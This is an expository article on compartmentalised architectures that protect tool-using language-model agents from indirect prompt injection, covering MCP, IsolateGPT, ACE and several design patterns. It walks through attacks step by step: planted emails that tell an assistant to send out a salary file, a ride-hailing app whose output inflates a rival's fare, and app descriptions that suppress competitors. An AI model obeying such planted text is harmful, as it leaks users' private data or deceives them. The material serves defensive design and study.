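# Modular architectures for secure language-model agents connected to many APIs and data sources

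## How a connected agent works and what a hostile input can do to it

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses which outside tools to call, receives the results and repeats until a task is done. The tools connect the model to services such as mailboxes, file stores, calendars, databases and payment systems. The agent therefore reads much text that its user did not write, and some of it may come from people who want the agent to act against the user. A modular design splits the application into compartments that run separately, each with its own privileges and a defined channel to the others. This is meant to limit the damage if hostile text misleads the model in one compartment. How much damage remains possible depends on where the designer divides the application.

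The running example is an assistant with six tools. It can read its user's inbox, read a cloud drive, edit a calendar, send email, fetch web pages and make payments.

### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes the cycle that most connected agents share. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise today's mail.

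1. The application builds a prompt. It contains the developer's general instructions, a description of every available tool with its parameters, and the user's request.
2. The model produces a sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The sequence is either an answer in ordinary language or a structured request to call a tool, here the one that reads the inbox.
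3. The application parses the request and decides whether to carry it out. The model cannot open a mailbox. It can only write text that asks for one.
4. The application appends the result, in this case the text of the emails, to the conversation history.
5. The application sends the whole history back to the model, which proposes another call or gives its final answer.

Hostile text enters at step 4, and ordinary code can still refuse a harmful call at step 3. Costa and colleagues model the planner, the component that decides what happens next, as a function P(σ, m) → (σ′, action). It takes the stored state σ and the latest message m, and returns a new state σ′ and one of three actions: query the model with a chosen history and set of tools, make a tool call, or finish. Their "basic planner" adds every message to the history and makes every call the model requests. Modular architectures change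 one or the other of these design choices.

### Tool adapters, data connectors and MCP

A tool adapter is the code that exposes one outside service to the agent as callable operations with typed arguments. The model learns about an operation from its tool description, which gives the operation's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a schema for its arguments. A weather tool, for instance, might be named "get_weather" and have one required argument, a text string for the location. A data connector is an adapter that fetches content from a data source. The assistant's inbox, drive and web tools are data connectors, while its email-sending and payment tools change things in the world.

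Many developers now build adapters to a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents discover and call tools that run as separate servers. The application that runs the model is called the host (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). It creates one client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. The client requests the list of tools, receives their descriptions, and later calls a tool by sending its name and arguments. When the maintainers released the current version in July 2026, the main development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports over 950 servers in the directory from which users of its Claude assistant can add connectors.

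The protocol already provides some separation between servers. Its design principles hold that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. So a calendar server cannot pull messages out of the mail server. But the separation ends when the host gathers the results from all the servers for the model. Text from the mail server then sits in the same context as the description of the payment tool, and the model can act on that text by calling the tool.

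Whoever builds the host largely decides which checks, if any, a proposed call must pass before it runs. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It also says that a person "should" always be able to deny a call, which in a specification of this kind is a recommendation, not a requirement.

### Indirect prompt injection

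Now a stranger emails the assistant's user. The message claims that the user has approved an audit, names a salary file on the drive, and tells any assistant reading the mail to send the file to an outside address. The user, who has not seen the message, asks for a summary of the day's mail. The application fetches the emails and appends them to the history. If the model follows the planted text, it proposes calls to read the file and then send it. The application executes both with the user's access rights, so the attacker needs neither a password nor a flaw in the code.

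In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent safeguard.

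The reason is that the application flattens all the messages into one continuous sequence of tokens (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*). Special markers show where the user's turn or a tool result begins. Nothing else in the model's architecture separates the parts, and the same computation processes an email's text and the developer's instructions. Training can make a model less likely to obey text in a tool result, but does not prevent it from doing so.

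Better training would also face the problem that an agent sometimes ought to follow instructions it finds in data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do list. The list is a tool result, and the user wants the agent to do what it says. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an indirect injection as a case in which the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. The same order to delete a file can be legitimate clean-up or sabotage, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish them.

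Willison is suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. He writes that this is a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can rephrase the message as often as necessary. A filter that stops most attempts is still useful because it makes an attack take more effort, but a designer should expect at least one attempt to get through and decide in advance what the misled model will be able to do.

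### The three ingredients of data theft

Willison identifies three conditions for data theft, which he calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. An attacker can trick an agent that meets all three into fetching the data and handing it over. Removing any one condition prevents the theft.

The running example has each ingredient in more than one form. The inbox and the drive hold private data. Strangers can write to the inbox, publish web pages and share files to the drive. Data can leave by email or, less obviously, by page fetching, because an agent that requests a web address on the attacker's server can put stolen text into the address. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an exit, along with images that load from outside and links that a user might click.

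A single adapter can be enough to leak private data. Willison cites a 2025 attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests that could expose the private material. He also lists cases against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, ChatGPT and about a dozen other products between 2023 and 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A company that controls the whole product can do this, but it is much harder when users combine adapters from different suppliers.

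A hostile input can also do damage without leaking private data, for example by making an agent send a fraudulent payment or wipe a calendar. Costa and colleagues add attacks that only increase costs, by making an agent take needless steps or call expensive tools. The three ingredients therefore work well as a test for leaks, but an agent that passes the test can still be dangerous.

### Reach

A more general way to ask what a misled model can do is to look at its reach: the set of operations and data that an attacker can affect through one compromised component. A small graph makes this concrete. It is an illustration and not an established measure. Let the nodes be sources of text, running models and operations. Draw an edge from A to B when A's output can steer B. If O is the set of all operations, then

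reach(c) = { o in O : a path leads from c to o }

for a compromised node c.

Siu and colleagues use a related graph, in which an edge means that one source has permission to access or influence another. The reach graph instead shows what can happen, whether or not anyone allowed it. The stranger in the example has no permission to touch the drive, yet a path runs from the email through the model to the drive.

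In the graph of an agent with one shared context, the inbox, the drive and the web each have an edge to the model, and the model has an edge to each of the six operations. A hostile email or web page therefore reaches all six operations in two steps.

Suppose the assistant is split into two compartments, each running its own copy of the model. The "reader" has the inbox and web tools, and the "actor" has the drive, the calendar, outgoing email and payments. An orchestrator, the trusted code that starts compartments and passes messages between them, gives both the user's request. If nothing flows from the reader to the actor, the email can reach only the reader's two operations, and the file on the drive is safe from it.

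That version is little use to someone who wants the meetings in today's mail added to the calendar. The two parts need a channel between them, and the result depends on what can pass through it.

| Arrangement | Operations a hostile email can reach | Can it get the drive file sent out? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared context | All six | Yes |
| Two compartments, no channel | Read inbox, fetch pages | No |
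| Two compartments, reader passes a free-text summary to the actor's model | All six | Yes |
| Two compartments, reader passes only a date and time, which the orchestrator puts into a calendar entry | Read inbox, fetch pages, edit calendar | No |

A free-text summary gives the attacker full reach again, because it can contain the attacker's instruction. If the channel carries only a date and time, the most the attacker can do through it is supply the wrong date or time.

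Two compartments are too few for these six tools. Even in the last arrangement, the reader has all of Willison's ingredients: a private inbox, a hostile email, and a page-fetching tool that can send data out. The attacker can no longer get the salary file but may still get the user's password-reset messages. Moving the web tool to the actor would close that route, but it would also expose the drive, outgoing email and payments to any hostile web page. The actor is also vulnerable through the drive, where a file shared by a stranger can reach four operations, including payments.

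The graph has three limits. It counts all operations equally, although a payment matters more than a calendar entry. It shows what a compromised part can steer but doesn't directly show where secrets go. For example, if the actor sends text from the drive back to the reader, that text is now close to a channel out of the system. Finally, an edge from A to B means only that A can steer B. The model may well ignore the planted text on a given day, so reach describes the worst case.

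### Older principles: least privilege, separation and the confused deputy

Operating-system designers had met the same problem by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. They wrote that this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it also helps designers decide where to install "firewalls". Another principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. A third is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share, because information could pass between users through each one. The single context of an undivided agent is also a shared mechanism, but it is shared by connectors instead of users.

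Privilege separation applies least privilege inside one program. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman rebuilt OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, this way in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. When it needs an operation that requires special rights, it sends a request to a small privileged monitor. The monitor checks the request against a list of what is permitted at that stage of the login and ends the session if the request is not listed. This separation limited the damage from known flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after it was built.

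Provos and colleagues also warned that an attacker who controls the unprivileged process can attack the interface between the parts. The monitor must therefore never hand over the private signing key, though it may sign a particular message. The same reasoning applies to the date-and-time channel. An agent is harder to secure than OpenSSH because a language model can be misled even when it works exactly as designed, whereas the network-facing part of OpenSSH can be taken over only if it contains a programming error.

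This kind of failure has long been called a confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy says the program "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. An agent is also a confused deputy when a stranger requests a drive file by email and the agent uses the user's access rights to send it.

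Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. Each ticket would both identify a file and grant access to it, so a file name alone would not give access. The distinction between a name and a capability also applies in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where a server may return a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, for use in later calls. Under MCP's guidance, where callers are authenticated, the handle is only a name, and the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

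Capabilities protect an agent less than they protected the compiler if one model holds all of them. The compiler's programmer could fix in code which capability served which purpose, but a model with capabilities for the drive and for outgoing email chooses between them based on text, including the attacker's. Protection comes from withholding a capability from the compartment that reads hostile content, or from tracking whose text led to the choice. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally examines the link to tracking. It relates freedom from confused-deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data should not influence trusted results.

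### How researchers measure a defence

Tests of agents often measure attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes under a given defence. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but a utility close to zero.

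Many of the published figures come from three benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent a tool result containing a planted instruction and records whether the agent makes the attacker's calls, which either harm the user directly or steal private data. Agent Security Bench covers a broader range of attacks, including instructions placed in the user's prompt, in tool results and in the agent's stored memory, across ten scenarios such as finance and online shopping. AgentDojo, which Hofer and colleagues used for their experiments, runs agents in simulated workspace, banking, travel and team-chat environments. It has over 900 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's, and after each run it checks the outcome, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred.

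Hofer and colleagues tested 80 such pairings with an automated method in which one language model writes an injection and revises it based on the target's response. The method succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. When they counted a pairing as broken if at least one of four independent attempts succeeded, the rate for GPT-5 was 30%. An attack success rate therefore depends on the model, the attack and the number of tries, and a low rate may only mean that nobody has yet adapted the attack to the defence.

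## Running each tool in its own compartment

Programs on early time-sharing computers shared one machine and could disturb each other's work, much as tools can in an agent with a single context. Operating-system designers responded with the process, an execution environment that keeps each program's data separate. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate equivalent in the agents it examined, whose tools all leave their results in one shared context.

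Hostile text does more harm the earlier it enters a shared context. It stays in the history, and the model rereads it before every later decision. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) groups undefended AgentDojo runs by the round in which the planted text first arrived. In runs of four rounds, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. None succeeded when it arrived in the fourth, perhaps because the agent had no steps left to act on it.

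A developer can separate tools by running each tool's code apart from the rest, as MCP does with its servers, or by giving each tool its own model context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) does both.

### One request through the hub and its spokes

IsolateGPT is built for "apps", which are tool adapters from outside developers, each with a description in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trust the host machine and assume nobody has tampered with the language model, though hostile text can still mislead it. They do not trust the apps or the content the apps handle. Each app runs in a compartment called a spoke, and a trusted compartment called the hub connects the spokes to the user and to each other.

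| Part | Code or model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hub operator | Code | Receives requests, starts spokes, relays messages, shows permission dialogs |
| Hub planner | Model | Picks the apps for a request from their descriptions |
| Hub memory | Database, with summaries written by a model | Holds the user's conversations across all apps |
| Spoke operator | Code | Checks message formats and exchanges messages with the hub |
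| Spoke model | Model | Plans and carries out the work of one app |
| Spoke memory | Database, with summaries written by a model | Holds the user's conversations with that app |

The operators act as an orchestrator. Only they can pass messages between compartments, and a model can send text only to its own operator. In the tests, every spoke used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, so a spoke's "own model" was a separate conversation with the same service.

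Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the system to email John Doe a file, annual_report.pdf, from a cloud drive.

1. The hub operator passes the request to the hub planner, along with the app descriptions and the earlier conversation. The planner names the email app as the primary app and the drive app as one that may have to help.
2. The hub operator looks in memory for any data the email app will need, asks the user's permission to share it, and starts the email spoke.
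3. The email spoke's model plans the task. It has a list of every function that IsolateGPT supports, but the list does not show which apps the user has installed. The model finds that it needs a file from elsewhere and reports this to its operator.
4. With the user's consent, the email operator requests that function from the hub. The hub operator finds a suitable app and sends back a format for the request and a format for the reply. A temporary identifier stands in for the drive app's name.
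5. The email model fills in the request, the user consents again, and the hub relays it. The drive operator checks the format before its own model calls the drive app. The reply returns by the same route, with another format check and another consent.
6. The email model prepares the message with its attachment. The user must approve the sending itself, because nobody can take an email back. The hub then shows the user the result.

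Steps 4 and 5 make up the inter-spoke protocol. A user who grants nothing in advance could face five permission dialogs for one attachment. IsolateGPT therefore also lets users grant a permission for a session or permanently, except for irreversible actions such as sending email.

The hub adds a warning to a dialog when an app requests help that the original plan did not include. For example, the warning appears if the user asked only for a summary of the day's mail and a hostile message leads the email spoke to request a file from the drive. The hub made its plan before the spoke read any mail, so the message cannot have altered the plan.

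An operator can confirm that a reply is a date, a whole number or a web address without involving the user, but this format check doesn't guarantee that the reply is safe. A correctly formed web address can carry stolen text, and if the format allows free text, any sentence passes. Wu and colleagues know of no foolproof way to detect a malicious instruction in free text, so they rely on the user to read the text.

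### What processes, containers and virtual machines separate

The operating system gives each process its own memory, so code in the drive spoke cannot read the email spoke's data directly. But by default, a process can open the user's files and use the network. Wu and colleagues therefore add two Linux restrictions. Seccomp limits what a process may request from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and setrlimit caps its processor time, memory and the size of the files it creates.

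A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system and the network, but containers on one machine normally share its kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, which gives hostile code fewer ways to escape, but it usually needs more memory and takes longer to start. gVisor is a middle option that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats all of these as applications of the old confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on.

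Designers choose how strictly to isolate a compartment based on what they expect to run in it. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, a tool can run in a short-lived container with no network access, read-only files, an unprivileged user account and a time limit. A currency converter with a built-in table of rates could work under all four restrictions, but a mail adapter could not because it needs the network.

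Outbound network rules limit where a tool can send stolen data. IsolateGPT restricts each app's requests to the app's own root domain, so a hostile weather app can contact only the weather company. The rule helps less with two of the running example's tools, because the page-fetching tool must be able to reach any site and the mail tool can send a message to any address through its provider's domain. For agents that operate a web browser, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called ceLLMate, which checks network requests instead of clicks because any change the agent makes to a website must eventually be sent in a request to the site's server.

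*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), an agent runtime from Amazon, combines the network rule with a rule that no process that can read private data may also send it. A container step that can read private source code has no network access, and neither does any later step of the same plan. If later steps had network access, one step could save a secret to a file and the next could send it out.

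How much a designer puts in each compartment also matters. Coding agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files and restricted network access, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). This keeps one task from contaminating another, but does not by itself separate the tools within a task. Many developers must also build their own sandboxes. Of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) compared, only OpenAI supplied a ready-made sandbox for agents, while the other three mainly gave customers guidance on building one.

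These mechanisms restrict the environment, but none checks whether a particular command, file or destination suits the user's task, a limit that *AgentWall* (2026) points out for containers and virtual machines. For example, a mail adapter that is allowed to send mail can also send a salary file if that file is inside its sandbox.

### An attack inside one app

Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within a single app. If a hostile email misleads the email spoke's model, the attacker controls what that model does with the email app. IsolateGPT aims only to keep the attack from spreading to other apps.

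This is a large exclusion in the running example, because one email app would normally both read the inbox and send messages. Its spoke therefore has all three of Willison's ingredients for data theft, even with the drive isolated. The attacker's reach falls from six operations to two, plus any requests to other spokes that the user approves. But those two operations are enough to forward a password-reset message to a stranger. The process boundary and the domain rule both allow that email, so only the dialog before sending can stop it.

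Boundaries drawn around apps follow how companies package their services. A designer concerned about injection would also split the email app itself into a reader and an actor, as in the running example.

### IsolateGPT's security tests

For comparison, Wu and colleagues built VanillaGPT, a system with the same features but no isolation between apps. They ran both systems on GPT-4 against 1,598 attacks: the 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark and 544 new ones that try to steal data from the system's memory.

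Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. The model itself recognised and refused many of the others. Attempts to steal data from another app succeeded most often, at 33% to 36% depending on the kind of data. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model react more strongly to openly harmful requests than to ones that merely copy information.

For IsolateGPT, Wu and colleagues instead counted how often an attack reached a permission dialog, because an attack there needs the user's permission to go beyond its own spoke. This happened in 7.6% of cases, and every dialog carried a warning. The researchers assume that users refuse when they see a warning, which would bring the success rate to zero. If users approved everything, up to 7.6% of the attacks could succeed. The tests contained only attacks, so they don't show how often the same warning would interrupt harmless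 work, and users who see many false warnings may stop reading them.

In one case study, an email contained instructions to send a confidential file from Google Drive to the attacker and then delete both the incoming and outgoing messages. VanillaGPT did all of it, while IsolateGPT stopped at the request for access to the drive. In another, which involved no attacker, a user gave details of heart surgery to an app that books medical appointments and later asked for a flight to Paris. VanillaGPT passed the medical history to the travel app, whose description loosely requested any personal information on record. IsolateGPT would have shared it too, but it first needed the user's permission. The user refused and then had to enter the booking details by hand.

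In a third case, the user wanted to compare fares from two ride-hailing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride included an instruction for the model to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare, and VanillaGPT followed it. In IsolateGPT, each app's model ran in its own spoke, and both fares came back unchanged.

### Three attacks through the hub

In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) reused the two ride-hailing apps in three attacks designed for IsolateGPT, which they ran on the system's public code. In that code, the hub contains a second model, the execution manager, which takes the planner's list of apps, calls one, reads its output and decides what to do next. In all three attacks, the user wants the fare from Main Street to Elm Avenue, MetroHail is benign and QuickRide is malicious.

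**Disrupting execution.** The plan is to call QuickRide and then MetroHail. Instead of a fare, QuickRide returns a warning that all fare-calculating tools are being used to distribute drugs. The execution manager reads this and stops before calling MetroHail. The user gets no fare, only a message about a technical error that does not mention QuickRide.

**Hijacking the execution manager.** This time MetroHail runs first and reports its correct fare. QuickRide then returns an instruction to report QuickRide's fare normally and inflate MetroHail's. The instruction is written so that QuickRide's own spoke model will repeat it word for word. It then enters the execution manager's context, and the manager shows the user the false fare. This is in effect the attack that IsolateGPT blocked in Wu and colleagues' case study, with the text adapted to pass through the spoke.

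**Manipulating the planner.** QuickRide's app description includes an instruction to leave MetroHail out of any fare calculation. The planner reads the descriptions of all the apps together and follows the instruction. The user sees one fare and does not learn that another app was available.

Li and colleagues demonstrate these attacks but give no success rates, so their work shows that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they would succeed. The damage was also limited to a missing fare, a false fare and a suppressed competitor, and no file left the system. The hijack is still the most serious of the three because the execution manager can call any app on the planner's list. If that list included a mailbox and a drive, the same attack would give access to emails and files, which are more valuable than fares.

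Wu and colleagues could respond in two ways. First, the design in their paper uses ordinary code where the public version has the execution manager, and it combines the results of independent apps in a separate, empty spoke. This would keep QuickRide's text away from the hub's controls, but it would not by itself protect the comparison, since the model in the empty spoke reads both apps' replies and could still misreport one. If the reply format allowed only a number, the instruction could not reach that model. Second, they assume that someone has vetted the app descriptions, which would rule out the planner attack as long as the vetting works.

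In the paper's version, however, text from a hostile app could reach the hub planner by a slower path. The hub logs what the spokes tell the user, has a model summarise the log, and gives the summary to the planner as context for later requests. This path is inferred only from Wu and colleagues' description of the memory, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### What may cross the boundary

In all three attacks, hostile text passed through a channel the designers had provided into the context of a model with more privileges than the app that wrote the text. No code escaped from its process or read another spoke's memory. On the reach graph, each attack is a path from a spoke's output or description to a model in the hub, and from that model to the other apps. *From Models to Services* (2026) lists IsolateGPT among designs whose guarantees do not depend on whether the model resists injection.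 That is true of the process boundaries, but not of a hub in which a model reads what the spokes return.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the missing property context isolation. What an agent learns from one server must not influence its behaviour toward another unless a policy explicitly permits the transfer. The public version of IsolateGPT fails this test when QuickRide's reply changes what the manager does with MetroHail. As a design rule, a boundary contains damage only if nothing that crosses it can act as an instruction to the receiving component.

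A design can satisfy the rule in two ways. First, the receiver can be ordinary code that never interprets the value. Li and colleagues do this in their own design, where app outputs stay typed data that no model reads. Second, the value can be too restricted to hold an instruction, like the date and time in the running example. A schema guarantees this only if it has no free-text fields. *SPA* checks every value against a declared schema, but it also sends untrusted text only to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

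Several designs from 2026 meet the rule only in part, and their results suggest how much a partial boundary helps. In Wen and colleagues' system, the main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw output in its own context and returns only values that fit a schema. Isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19%. With further checks on the workers' calls and returned text, the rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed 64.36% of legitimate tasks on AgentDojo, against 63.54% without the defence, so the separation did not measurably reduce utility. The main agent is still a model that reads the returned values, which may be why some attacks succeed.

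In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) split an email assistant on an open-source agent platform into two agents. The reader agent sees the raw emails and can only store a summary, while the actor agent can send email but sees only that summary. They first ran 22,899 injections from a public Microsoft challenge against an undivided agent using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and kept the 649 that succeeded for further tests. Of these, 2 worked against the split agent, 92 worked against an undivided agent that had to write its summary in a fixed JSON format, and none worked when both measures were combined.

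Under the reach graph's worst-case assumptions, this design should gain little, because its format includes a free-text summary of the email's body. Material from the injections did appear in the reader's summaries, at a rate of 63.7%, but it was mostly no longer persuasive by the time the actor read it. However, the attackers had written those messages for a single agent, and Cheng and Tsao did not test any written to survive summarising. The undivided agent's 100% failure rate also results from how the attacks were selected, and a second run might not have reproduced every success. The result is good evidence that splitting an agent defeats attacks meant for an undivided one. The hijack of IsolateGPT, which used text written to make the spoke repeat it, is a reason to expect less protection against an attacker who knows about the split.

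*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a defence for agents built into web browsers, in which a quarantined agent inspects suspicious tool descriptions and results and cleans them before a privileged agent reads them. The privileged agent still receives text, so the quarantined agent acts as a filter, and any malicious instructions it misses can get through.

Compartments can also communicate through shared files and records that nobody designed as a channel. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that a policy which inspects each agent separately will miss risks that arise when agents share files. Those files can leak secrets or carry instructions. In the running example, if the reader may write a free-text title for a calendar entry and the actor later reads the calendar, a stranger's text can reach the actor without passing through the orchestrator. The paper proposes a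 ledger that records what has influenced each file, so that an agent that opens the file inherits its restrictions.

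## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

The attacks on IsolateGPT that used app outputs worked because a model read those outputs while it was still choosing the next call. One remedy is to have the planner choose the tool calls while its context contains only the user's request, and then have ordinary code carry them out. A hostile email then arrives after the planner has made the choices it was meant to influence.

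In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this rule with the current kind of language model, so they describe six patterns that each give up some tasks in exchange for protection. The patterns differ in how much hostile text can get back to a model, and therefore in what an attacker can still change.

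### Six patterns and what each leaves open

The action selector is the strictest pattern. The model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list, and no results return to the model. A customer-service chatbot of this kind might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the right settings page. In the running example, the assistant could offer "show today's mail" and "open this week's calendar". The stranger's message about the salary file would appear on the user's screen and might deceive the user, but no model would read it. This also means the assistant could not summarise the mail.

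The plan-then-execute pattern lets a model read the results of calls but keeps the list of calls fixed. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Before reading anything else, the planner writes down two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address with the body left blank. A model later fills in the body from the calendar entries. A stranger who has sent an invitation with instructions in its title can change only the body of the email, which is one argument of one of the six operations. The stranger cannot redirect the email, because the planner has already fixed the address, and cannot access the drive, because the plan does not use it.

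The protection weakens as the plan leaves more arguments blank. When the user says "reply to whoever sent the latest invoice", the recipient comes from the mail, and an attacker may supply it. The protection also depends on what carries out the steps. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe executors that range from a simple loop of function calls to a complete agent that works on one step at a time. If the executor is an agent, a hostile web page can cause it to misuse any tool it holds during that step. They therefore recommend giving it only the tools the step requires, so that an executor adding up a bill with a calculator cannot send email.

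The map-reduce pattern is for tasks that involve many documents. A separate model reads each document and returns a short answer, and a later step combines the answers. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user wants to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. For each file, a model answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. If a stranger has shared a file to the drive, its text can make the model answer yes, and the accounts department will receive a file it should not have. The file cannot change the answers for other files or cause a salary file to be attached. The combining step can be ordinary code, or it can be a model if the answers are too restricted to carry an instruction. That model should not see file names, since whoever shares a file can put instructions in its name.

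Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans and can request tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools and returns only data. The orchestrator can store the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model uses by name without seeing their contents.

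Costa and colleagues describe the variable mechanism as an algorithm. When a tool returns a value v, the code creates a new name x, records in memory that x stands for v, and shows the model only x. When the model requests a call with x as an argument, the code looks up x and inserts v. Constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model can produce at each point, can ensure that the model uses only existing names.

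Suppose the user wants to send their availability to the organiser named in an email. The planner requests a message to `$ADDRESS`, and a quarantined model finds the address in the email. The stranger who wrote the email cannot add a tool call, but they can have the user's availability sent to any address they choose by putting that address in the email.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the planner writes a complete program that can call tools and quarantined models. For the boss's schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model format the entries, and sends the result. A hostile invitation can still alter the text of the email. If the program branches on untrusted content, the attacker can also influence which branch runs, but only among those the planner wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite CaMeL as an example of this pattern. According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL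 runs such programs in a custom Python interpreter that restricts data and control flow.

The last pattern, context minimisation, deals with hostile text in the user's own request, which may come from a malicious user or from a website the user has pasted from. The system uses the request to choose an action, then removes the request from the context before a model writes the answer. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot for a quote on a car and add an instruction to grant a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search for current offers. The system then deletes the request, so the model writes its reply from the offers alone. If the user of the running example pastes a web page into a question about meetings, text hidden in the page can still change which search the assistant runs, but it cannot directly influence how the model presents the results.

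### How ACE plans without seeing the apps

A planner that reads tool descriptions written by outside developers takes in untrusted text before it plans anything. This is how QuickRide's description kept MetroHail out of IsolateGPT's plan. ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute, named after its three phases), which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, keeps the descriptions out of the first stage of planning too. Its threat model is an attacker who can control everything about one or more installed apps, including their descriptions, schemas, code and output.

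In the first phase, the abstract planner sees the user's request but no information about the installed apps. It calls a model twice. In the first call, the model invents apps that would be useful for the request. Each of these "abstract apps" has a name, a description and declared types for its inputs and output, but no working code. For a request to summarise a file, the model might invent one app that loads a document and another that summarises text. Li and colleagues expect these invented apps to match real ones fairly well because most apps fall into familiar groups, such as file access and data retrieval.

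The second call writes a plan that uses the abstract apps. For the fare comparison, a plan in this style would look roughly like this:

```
def main():
    metro: float = MetroHailFare(start="Main Street", end="Elm Avenue")
    quick: float = QuickRideFare(start="Main Street", end="Elm Avenue")
    return f"MetroHail: {metro}, QuickRide: {quick}"
```

Plans are written in a restricted form of Python. Each plan is one function that takes no arguments and returns a string, and every variable has a declared type. Plans can use conditions and loops, but a for-loop can only count through integers, a while-loop can only test a single variable, and neither can stop early with a break statement. The language also restricts file access and features that create new code while a program runs. These limits make a plan easier to analyse before it runs. Li and colleagues chose Python partly because models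 write it well, but its behaviour is so complex that they offer no formal proof of the system's privacy guarantees.

Some requests are hard to understand without knowing the agent's environment, so ACE has an optional context field that describes it and what the agent can generally do there. The text must come from a fully trusted source and contain nothing written by an app.

In the second phase, the concrete planner looks for an installed app that can do the job of each abstract app. It first converts all the app descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and discards installed apps whose embeddings are too far from those of the abstract apps. A model then compares one abstract app with one installed app at a time and decides whether the installed app can do the job. Because the model makes each decision separately, QuickRide's description cannot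 make it reject MetroHail. A translation layer, also produced with a model, handles small differences between the abstract and installed apps, such as the order of their arguments. When several apps fit, ACE favours those that need fewer privileges, and it rejects any plan that would send data to an app that isn't cleared to receive it.

A hostile app description could still mislead the model about that app. In the worst case, the app would get a task it should not have and receive whatever task data its clearance allows.

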